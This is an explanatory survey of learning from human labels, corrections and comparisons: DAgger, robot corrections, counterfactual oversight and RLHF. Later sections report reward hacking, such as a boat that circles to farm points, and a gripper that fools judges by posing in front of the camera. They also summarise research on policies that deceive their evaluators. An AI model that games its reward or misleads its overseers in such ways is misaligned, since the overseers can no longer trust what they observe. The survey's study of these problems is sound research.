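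Which of these answers is best depends on the purpose. A photographer who wants a flash to reach the subject nearly every time might choose 9 metres. A robot that must not hit anything would be safer with the 0.1-quantile, which is 1 metre.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general principle. Let Y be the uncertain outcome, x a prediction and S(x, Y) the loss. A loss function elicits a property of Y's probability distribution, such as its mean, if predicting that property gives a lower expected loss E[S(x, Y)] than any other prediction. Squared error elicits the mean, absolute error the median, and quantile loss the chosen quantile. Several loss functions can elicit the same property. For example, the loss φ(Y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(Y − x) elicits the mean for any strictly convex function φ with slope φ′, and φ(x) = x² gives squared error.

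Gneiting simulates a volatile asset price to show how a loss that doesn't match the goal can favour the worse forecaster. One forecaster knows how the price is generated and always predicts its true mean, while another always predicts 0.05. The second has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97, because the median is well below the mean. Gneiting therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance either the loss function or the property they should report.

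Accepting any answer within a tolerance is also a loss function, with a loss of 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. Gneiting notes that the best prediction is then the midpoint of the interval most likely to contain the outcome. With labels of 1, 2 and 9 metres and a tolerance of half a metre, the best prediction is 1.5 metres, which is within the tolerance for two of the three labels. This differs from the best prediction under each of the three losses in the table.

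Some properties, such as the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), can't be elicited by any loss function. If the same report is best for two distributions, it must also be best for a mixture of them, because the expected loss for the mixture is a weighted average of their expected losses. An outcome that is always 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one that is always 10. A loss that elicited the variance would therefore make 0 the best report for an even mixture of the two, but the variance of that mixture is 25.

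*Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) explains that the variance can still be elicited together with the mean. One way is to have the learner predict both Y and Y² under squared error. For the labels 1, 2 and 9, the best predictions are 4 and about 28.7. The variance is the second prediction minus the square of the first, or about 12.7.

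## Driving and robot arms: labelling continuous actions by demonstration

When a driver turns the wheel three degrees to the left, that steering angle becomes the label for the camera image recorded at the same moment. Thousands of these pairs make an ordinary regression data set. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on recorded actions, treating them like any other labels. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe a small drone that learned to follow a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker, with the hiker's walking direction as the label. They also describe a car that learned to steer from a single front camera well enough to drive in traffic on local roads.

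One recorded angle and a loss function are enough to score every other angle for the same image, as with the bank's profit forecast. However, only the images the driver recorded have labels. A learner that steers slightly too far to the right next sees the road from a position the driver rarely occupied. The recordings contain few examples of steering back from there, so the learner's next action is likely to be worse and take it further from the driver's path. Researchers call this compounding error.

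### How mistakes add up

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much worse than the expert the learner can do. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and each of the T steps in a run carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the limit would be εT. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT is 1 and εT² is 100, so under the εT² bound the learner could fail at every step.

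The square arises because a longer run has both more chances for a mistake and more steps left to suffer from it. If any mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, and the chance of a mistake is 1% per step, the car spends an average of about 37 steps of a 100-step run in the ditch. In a ten-step run, it spends only about half a step there. Making the run ten times longer thus increases the time in the ditch about 70 times.

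Ross and colleagues also cite a case in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It makes about one mistake in 100 items when it is given the correct previous item, but is expected to make about 29 when it has to use its own previous prediction.

Mistakes matter much less if they are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's extra cost is then at most uεT. If u is 3, the limit in the example is 3 instead of 100. But if the car can go over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before. This limit also requires a different ε, measured in the situations that the learner itself reaches, so recordings of an expert aren't enough to calculate it.

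### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learned policy drives, and the computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
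4. The new labels join the old ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

When the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert labels that view "steer left", an example that the expert's own driving would rarely provide. The expert can also make some of the driving decisions in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the training data with situations that later policies never reach.

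The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to the length of a run. After that many rounds, at least one policy's error rate in the situations it encounters is close to the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected data. The uεT limit depends on the first of these error rates, which may still be high if no policy the learner can represent matches the expert across all the collected data.

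The researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The program controlled only the steering. Five times per second, it chose a number from −1 to 1 based on a tiny version of the game's image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human expert labelled about 1,000 images per lap.

More laps did not improve behavioural cloning, because the expert's laps were nearly identical. DAgger used one lap per round, and its policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. An earlier method, which chose at random among policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Since more labels alone had not helped behavioural cloning, DAgger's improvement came from labelling different images.

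In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no examples to follow. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to get unstuck.

The benefit was smaller for reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the program used its previous answer to help identify the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Earlier mistakes could not change the image of the letter, which made up most of the input.

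### Small errors in continuous actions

In the εT² bound, ε is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. With a steering wheel, the two actions almost always differ. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. A learner that sees n exact values can get within about 1/n of such a function and still be expected to miss the exact value on 100% of inputs. ε is then 1, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

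The obvious alternative is to measure the size of each error, but small errors may not stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this under assumptions that seem to favour the learner:

- The situation and the action are lists of real numbers, and together they determine the next situation by a fixed rule. The learner does not know the rule.
- The system is stable. The effects of a disturbance shrink exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all.
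- The expert's action changes smoothly with the situation and involves no chance.
- The learner receives a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot practise or ask for more.
- The learned policy is also smooth and considers only the current situation. It may add random noise, but the noise has the same distribution in every situation.

For some tasks of H steps that meet these conditions, the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's situations, until it reaches a ceiling. 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. No training method can avoid this growth, even if it is given the designer's scoring rule.

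If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H, or about a million after 20 steps. This holds for every kind of policy if the situation takes enough numbers to describe.

The proof that errors can grow even in a stable system uses two systems, A and B, each with its own expert. Two numbers describe the situation, and one of them, the drift, is always zero in the relevant demonstrations. These demonstrations look the same in both systems, so the learner cannot tell which system it is in or how the expert would respond if the drift were not zero.

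Suppose the learner copies the expert perfectly whenever the drift is zero. It must still choose a number a, which sets how it responds to drift. In one version of the example, each step multiplies the drift by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B:

| Learner's response to drift | Multiplier in A | Multiplier in B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as A's expert (a = −1.5) | 0 | −2.375 |
| Same as B's expert (a = 0.875) | 2.375 | 0 |
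| Best compromise (a = −0.3125) | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

The drift shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so at least one is outside that range. Even with the best compromise, a drift of one millimetre grows to about 17 centimetres in 30 steps.

The drift would die out in either system if the learner did nothing. But in system A, this happens only because the drift interacts with the other number, and copying the expert cancels that interaction. A learner that knew the system's rules could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

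Simchowitz and colleagues discuss several remedies, most of which relax the conditions on the learned policy. A policy with memory can identify which system it is in by comparing its last action with what happened next. Another option is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the situation again. Because the policy does not react to drift during a chunk, the system's own stability can reduce the drift.

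Randomness can help too, if it depends on the situation. In a one-dimensional version of the example, the policy can choose with equal probability between two opposite responses, one that cancels the error completely and one that enlarges it. The chance that any error remains then halves with each step. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can represent this kind of choice.

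In simulations of a system built for the proof, plain behavioural cloning got worse in use as its error on held-out demonstrations fell, and it did worse than random actions. Diffusion policies had smaller errors than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the errors further. The researchers designed this system to be difficult, so the results don't show how often real robots have the same problem. But they offer a reason why action chunking and diffusion policies, which were already popular in robotics, work well.

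The remaining remedy is to record the expert in situations spread widely around the usual path. If the spread is wide enough, even plain behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the expert has to show how to recover. In theory, this removes the need to question the expert repeatedly, as DAgger does.

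### Corrections by human operators

DAgger's labelling step is awkward for people because they must choose steering angles for a car they are not driving. Many robotics teams therefore use human-gated DAgger, in which an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The operator's actions become new labels. The robot usually runs a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reports that each round of corrections raised the success rate on three real tasks, while the amount of steering the robot needed fell or stayed about the same.

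Ordinary demonstrations rarely show how to recover from an error. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. They doubt that operators can fill the gap by staging errors in advance, because a policy's real errors may be different. This is a reason to keep collecting corrections despite the theoretical case for noise, since small random disturbances to the expert's movements probably won't produce every error a policy can make, such as all the ways of dropping a shirt.

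In RaC, an operator who sees the robot about to fail first moves it back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task. The trial ends there, because later situations would depend partly on what the operator had done. Moving back is easier to learn than the task itself and lets the robot try again, although a perfect demonstration would not include it because it makes no progress. If each attempt to put a collar on a hanger works 60% of the time, and the robot can always reset, it will succeed within three attempts 94% of the time.

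RaC's policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but on a different robot. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations. It also did better than training on corrections that only pushed the task forward.

An operator may not notice a robot's mistake until it has become serious. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system for robot hands that stores the last five seconds of the robot's states, so the operator can return the robot to a state before the error grew and start the correction there. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) tests proactive corrections, which operators make before an error occurs.

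Watching constantly is also tiring, so some systems decide when to ask for help. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) does this with a model that estimates progress on the task. In its tests, the new method rarely interrupted runs that were going well, while two earlier methods often did.

### What a correction means

Treating a correction as an exact label can teach the policy accidental details. Suppose an operator always lines up a plug precisely from side to side but brings it in from varying heights. The sideways position matters, but the height may not. *BEE* (2026) learns how much people's corrections vary in each dimension of the action, and keeps the policy close to them only where they are consistent. It divides the penalty for deviating by the variance. With squared error, a deviation of 2 millimetres would have a penalty of 4 where corrections typically vary by 1 millimetre, but only 0.25 where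 they vary by 4 millimetres. BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) also looks for the reason behind a correction. Corrections used as plain labels help only when there are enough of them in similar situations. Here, a model proposes explanations, for example that the robot should not tilt a mug while putting it down. The system then writes a cost function that penalises tilting only during placement. A few corrections thus produce a function that can label movements nobody has corrected.

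Corrections also have problems that collecting more of them won't solve. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note that a person taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts correct it inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore combine corrections with a reward function. A person marks each trial as a success or a failure, and the reward function subtracts one point for every step and many more for a failure, so quick successes score highest.

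A second model learns to predict the score still to come. The system marks an action as good if the results that followed beat this prediction by enough, and as bad otherwise. It always marks human corrections as good. The policy trains on all the actions with their marks, and in use it is instructed to produce good ones. Bad actions can therefore stay in the training data without the robot copying them.

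Amin and colleagues trained a robot to assemble cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 trials without help and 360 with corrections. The robot then completed twice as many boxes per hour. Rewards can also work without corrections. When the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, two rounds of 600 trials brought the success rate to 97%.

Corrections may be enough, without reinforcement learning, where success matters more than speed. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 57 of 60 trials. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 58, but mainly made the policy faster.

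Rewards probably matter more on longer tasks. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that systems which use interventions only as action labels waste what the robot could learn from its own successes, failures and partial progress. They trained one policy on the shared experience of 16 two-armed robots, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. The policy averaged 95% success across eight tasks, and the largest gains were on tasks that took three to five minutes, such as making tea.

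### Labelling a random sample of decisions

A system in regular use may make far more decisions than people can watch, so the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed labelling only a small random sample of them. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the system makes each decision before a random draw determines whether a person will label it. The system keeps learning from these labels while in use.

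The order matters because a system that could identify in advance which decisions people would label could behave well only on those. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a related version in which the system has a very small chance of consulting a person each time it is about to act. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

If the system cannot predict which decisions will be drawn for labelling, there can be no noticeable difference between those decisions and the rest. Good performance on the labelled decisions is therefore evidence of good performance in use. An ordinary training set doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a company labels only daytime drives, good performance on them may be weak evidence of good performance at night. The random sample also comes from situations that the system itself has reached, so the error rate on it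 is the kind that the uεT bound requires. Arbital suggests that less demanding measures will usually be enough, but that this method is useful for thinking about very powerful systems.

The guarantee concerns typical performance, so it offers little protection against rare failures. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and people label 1% of them. If 5% of the decisions are bad, about 50 of the day's 1,000 labels will mark a bad decision. If all 1,000 labelled decisions are good, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 failures a day. A failure that happens once in a million decisions would occur every ten days on average, but people would label one only about once in nearly three years.

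The labels also arrive after the system has acted, which is too late if a single mistake could kill someone. In an older experiment with Atari games by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, a person watched the learner and stepped in before it could take a catastrophic action. A second program then learned to imitate the person's decisions about when to intervene, which reduced the human work. That program learns from dangers the person has already met, so it may miss new kinds.

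## A simulated robot's backflip: learning a reward function from comparisons

A person can demonstrate a task or correct a robot only if they can work its controls well enough. Hardly anyone could steer Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg, through a backflip. But most people can recognise a backflip, so they can judge the robot's attempts. A programmer can also try to write a formula that scores the attempts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI tried both methods.

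### A formula for a backflip

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the reward function that the researchers wrote by hand. At each step of the simulation, the robot receives

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide)

The terms have these meanings:

- Backroll is the speed at which the robot's body rotates backwards.
- Height is how high the body is.
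- Effort is each joint's motor command times the speed at which the joint turns, added up over the three joints.
- Backslide is the speed at which the robot travels backwards.

Backroll multiplies everything else, so the other terms affect the reward only while the robot is rotating. With a backroll of 5, a height of 1, an effort of 2 and a backslide of 1, the reward is 5 × 1.55 = 7.75. A robot that jumps just as high without rotating gets 0, and one that rolls forwards gets a negative reward.

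The formula mainly rewards turning backwards as far as possible, because adding up the rotation speeds over a run gives the total angle turned. It has no term for landing, so landing well helps only because a robot that has fallen over can't keep flipping.

The formula took two hours to write, and the robot learned to flip with it. But the researchers found that flip much less elegant than one the robot learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. That is their own opinion, and members of the team also made the comparisons, so the test wasn't blind. Still, a person comparing two flips can take a clumsy landing into account without having anticipated it.

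### A boat that never finished the race

A written reward can also go wrong in ways its author doesn't foresee. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race.

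The program instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average, and the score was the only measure of performance the program received.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A person designs a potential-based reward by assigning each state s a value Φ(s), such as the distance travelled along the course, and giving the learner a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, going from the 200-metre mark to the 300-metre mark earns 100 points and going back loses 100, so a lap of the lagoon earns nothing overall.

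Language models can now write reward functions too. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an earlier system, Eureka, in which GPT-4 wrote reward code and improved it over many training runs. It reports that Eureka's rewards were as good as those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments. But Eureka relied on coarse measures such as the success rate. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) observe that the resulting policies often reach the goal without following the instructions on how to get there. In their system, a model watches the robot's behaviour, summarises what went wrong and revises the code, so this method also depends on judgements of what the robot did.

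### Tasks that no reward function can express

Some tasks can't be expressed with the usual kind of reward function, a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses.

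In a version with two rooms, suppose a robot turns left or right in each, and the designer wants both turns to be the same. Let the rewards be a for left and b for right in the first room, and c for left and d for right in the second. The two acceptable routes earn a + c and b + d, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair has the same total, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

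A reward function can express other tasks only loosely. Suppose the robot makes two turns and at least one must be left. Giving one point per left turn ranks all three acceptable routes above the unacceptable one. But left-left then scores 2 and the other two acceptable routes score 1, so a learner that maximises reward always turns left twice. Rewards that made the three routes equally good would make right-right equally good too.

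Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Nearly every condition included some sets that no Markov reward function could express. These sets tended to become more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. For finite environments, the researchers give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

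*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that this limit applies to rewards defined on the same states as the task. Adding information to the state can avoid it. If the state in the second room records which way the robot turned in the first, a reward can penalise a change of direction. Recording the whole history would require many more states, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

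Another option is to use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this can pick out any set of policies that involve no chance. In the two rooms, one reward could be 1 for turning left in the first room and −1 for turning left in the second, and the other reward could be its opposite. Requiring both totals to be at least 0 then allows only the two acceptable routes.

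A reward function learned from people still has the limit if it has the same inputs, but learning it this way can save people from having to put trade-offs into numbers.

### What a perfect demonstration leaves out

Demonstrations also avoid the need for a formula, but they may not reveal these trade-offs. Suppose an expert stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. A clumsier robot that stacks at the same speed knocks its tower over every time. It would do better to go slowly, but the expert never does, so behavioural cloning has no examples of slow stacking to copy.

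Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which could in principle lead the robot to slow down. But the expert's towers are tall, stable and quick to build, so they don't show which of these qualities matters most. One reward function might give 3 points for height and 1 for stability, and another might give 1 for height and 3 for stability. Both give the expert's tower the maximum of 4. If the robot can build only a tall, wobbly tower or a short, stable one, the first function gives the tall tower a higher score and the second gives the short one a higher score. A person can settle whether height or stability matters more by choosing the better of the two imperfect towers.

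### From pairs of clips to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method behind the 900-comparison backflip. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward predicted by a reward model.
2. The computer takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. A person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
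3. The reward model learns from the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to each step. Adding these up gives totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the totals into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero is, so the researchers shifted the predicted rewards to have an average of zero.

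The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. In this example, it is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. Chen and colleagues used the same loss to learn depth from judgements of which point is nearer. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discard pairs that the person can't compare.

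People judge whole clips, but the model has to score individual steps. It can do this because anything that appears equally in both clips cancels out. If both clips show the same crouch but only one continues into a flip, the person's preference changes the scores of the steps after the crouch. Over hundreds of different pairs, the model can learn which situations and actions people tend to like.

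People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%. For a wrong keypress on a pair whose totals differ by 10, this assumption reduces the loss from about 10 to about 3.

The researchers train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and show people the pairs of clips on which the models disagree most. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

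### What a few hours of judging achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These tasks already had reward functions, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to measure success. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a longer version of the paper, explains that they also removed other clues to the reward by covering the Atari score with a black rectangle and hiding the end of each game. A game that ends when the player dies would reveal to the learner that dying is bad.

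The judges were mostly contractors who received a short description of each task. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right and, if that was a tie, the one in which it was higher. For the Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes. Each comparison took three to five seconds.

On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, human judgements worked much better than the same number of answers calculated from the true reward. The judges were told to prefer robots that stood upright, which apparently helped the robot learn to walk. The true reward included a similar bonus, but that bonus was less useful.

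The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons. With a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more points, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. It learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human judges, the method usually did about as well as with the simulated judge or slightly worse.

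Qbert and Enduro were exceptions. In Qbert, the program trained by people never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, it did better than a program trained on the score. A program driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score, but people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

The judges saw less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. For an Atari game, they judged 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 of the 50 million steps of training. The reward model scored the rest. Judging took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. At the US minimum wage, five hours cost about $36, not much more than the $25 spent on computing, so reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little money.

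The method also worked for goals that had no reward function. Besides the backflip, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the system learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep its car level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background sometimes disrupted this behaviour.

The researchers chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. To test whether comparisons were also easier to learn from, they trained some reward models on the exact total reward of each clip instead. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better.

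### Judging the learner's current behaviour

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the policy still behaved almost at random. The resulting reward models captured only part of each task. In Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

An early reward model has not been trained on skilled play, so its scores for skilled play are unreliable, yet the policy is trained to maximise those scores. The comparisons therefore need to be on-policy, meaning that they show the current policy's behaviour. DAgger solves a similar problem for demonstrations. In the main experiments, the researchers collected many comparisons at the start and progressively fewer as training went on. On the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that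 new behaviour had enough influence.

People may find later comparisons harder. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated two-legged robot and used the most common answer. They compared the results with those of a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table gives each policy's score as a share of the score of a policy trained directly on the true reward:

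| Task | People, after the first round | Simulated judge, after the first round | People, after the last round | Simulated judge, after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 66% | 54% | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 87% | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 101% | 96% | 53% | 60% |

People's answers were more useful when the robot was flailing about than when it had nearly mastered the task. The final scores are somewhat biased towards the simulated judge, because its answers came from the same true reward used to measure the results. But people did miss real differences. The robot they trained to walk was technically running, since both its feet left the ground at once.

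In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model instead of a person judges clips of a simulated robot arm, either in pairs or in longer lists. Ranking a list works like a series of choices, first picking the best clip, then the best of those left. For three clips with totals of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 67% × 73%, or 49%.

Real robots can't practise for as long as simulated ones, so *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) replaces the usual reinforcement learning algorithm with algorithms that make better use of stored data. People also differ in what they want, and each person may give only a few unreliable answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups similar users and learns one reward function for each group.

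### Other feedback as a choice

A comparison is a choice between two clips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many other kinds of feedback can also be treated as choices. To interpret an action, the learner needs to know what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for:

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
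|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Any push on the robot | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or punishment | Either one | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
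| Written reward function | Any reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |

Let r(c) be the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. The probability that the person chooses c is

P(c) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′))

where the sum covers all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With β = 3, totals of 2 and 1 give a preference of 95% instead of 73%, and with β = 0 the person chooses at random.

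The same formula lets a learner combine different kinds of feedback. The learner starts with a range of possible reward functions and gives more weight to those that make the person's choices likely. For example, someone who switches a robot off has shown that standing still was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

We can learn more from a demonstration under this approach than in the task of naming an even number, where "4" left the other cells blank. If people choose roughly the best trajectory available, each of the others is probably worse or equally good. This conclusion depends on guessing correctly what the person could have done. For example, if an expert had no time to build slowly, we can't infer that they preferred to build quickly.

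The learner also treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a final definition. It assumes that the designer chose a function that works well in training, and it stays uncertain about other situations. This could help a robot that meets something new after training. It would not have helped with the CoastRunners boat, which went wrong during training, unless somebody had noticed and given further feedback.

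Jeon and colleagues also had a learner choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In their simple test environments, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate.

Corrections can provide comparisons as well as labels. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats the corrected movement as better than the one it replaced. It also compares moments before the correction, because the timing of a correction is evidence about when the robot's behaviour became unacceptable.

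### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description is a score for a group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference is a judgement of which of two such groups is better.

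The researchers simulated all the feedback. They generated the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward, and the demonstrations and corrections from expert policies. For each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model on 10,000 examples and then used it to train a policy.

No kind of feedback was best in every environment. In three environments, some kinds did as well as the expert policies, but in others, such as Swimmer and Ant, all did much worse than the true reward. The two kinds of description generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for Swimmer. Comparisons, the usual choice, were often no better than the alternatives. Descriptions were also more robust than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

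Descriptions worked well in simulation, but may not when people provide them. A simulated description gives the average true reward of a group of similar moments, such as those when the robot leans forward at a certain speed. A person would have to recognise the group and estimate that average, which seems much harder than choosing between two clips.

A reward model that closely matched the true reward didn't always produce a good policy. In the Ant task, the match was close but the policy did poorly. In the Humanoid task, which simulates a human body, reward models that matched less well produced policies nearly as good as the expert's. Checking a reward model against stored data is therefore a poor substitute for training a policy with it.

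Averaging the reward models from all six kinds worked as well as the best single kind for Half-Cheetah, but no better than a single kind did on average for Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

### What the judge can't see

A reward function learned from comparisons can reward only what the judges believe happened. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The judges couldn't easily see the gap, so they mistook this for grasping, and the reward model learned to reward it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

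Training can favour such behaviour over real attempts to grasp. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a failure 0, and the robot's attempts succeed half the time, so they are worth 5 on average. If the judge sees the gripper in front of the object and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is a grasp, the judge values the pose at 8, and training favours the pose. If the judge thinks the chance is only 40%, the pose is valued at 4, and training favours real attempts.

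Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that judges compare the rewards they expect, given what they can see. A standard reward model then learns to score behaviour by how good it looks to them, and the policy that looks best may not be the best one. If it isn't, and the same events always look the same to the judge, the policy must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy. It may lead the judge to overestimate its results more, as the gripper did, or it may give up some real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare the second fault to a student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

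Even a judge who sees the whole result may lack important information. Suppose a program is asked to draw an original picture but alters an existing one instead. The program needs to find only one picture to copy, but a judge would have to check every existing picture to be sure the new one was original. Showing the judge which pictures the program had looked at would help, but this may not be possible if the program memorised them during training.

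Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a response to what the judge believed had happened. If a judge praises the gripper because they think it has grasped the object, the learner should conclude that grasping is good, not that placing the gripper in front of the camera is good.

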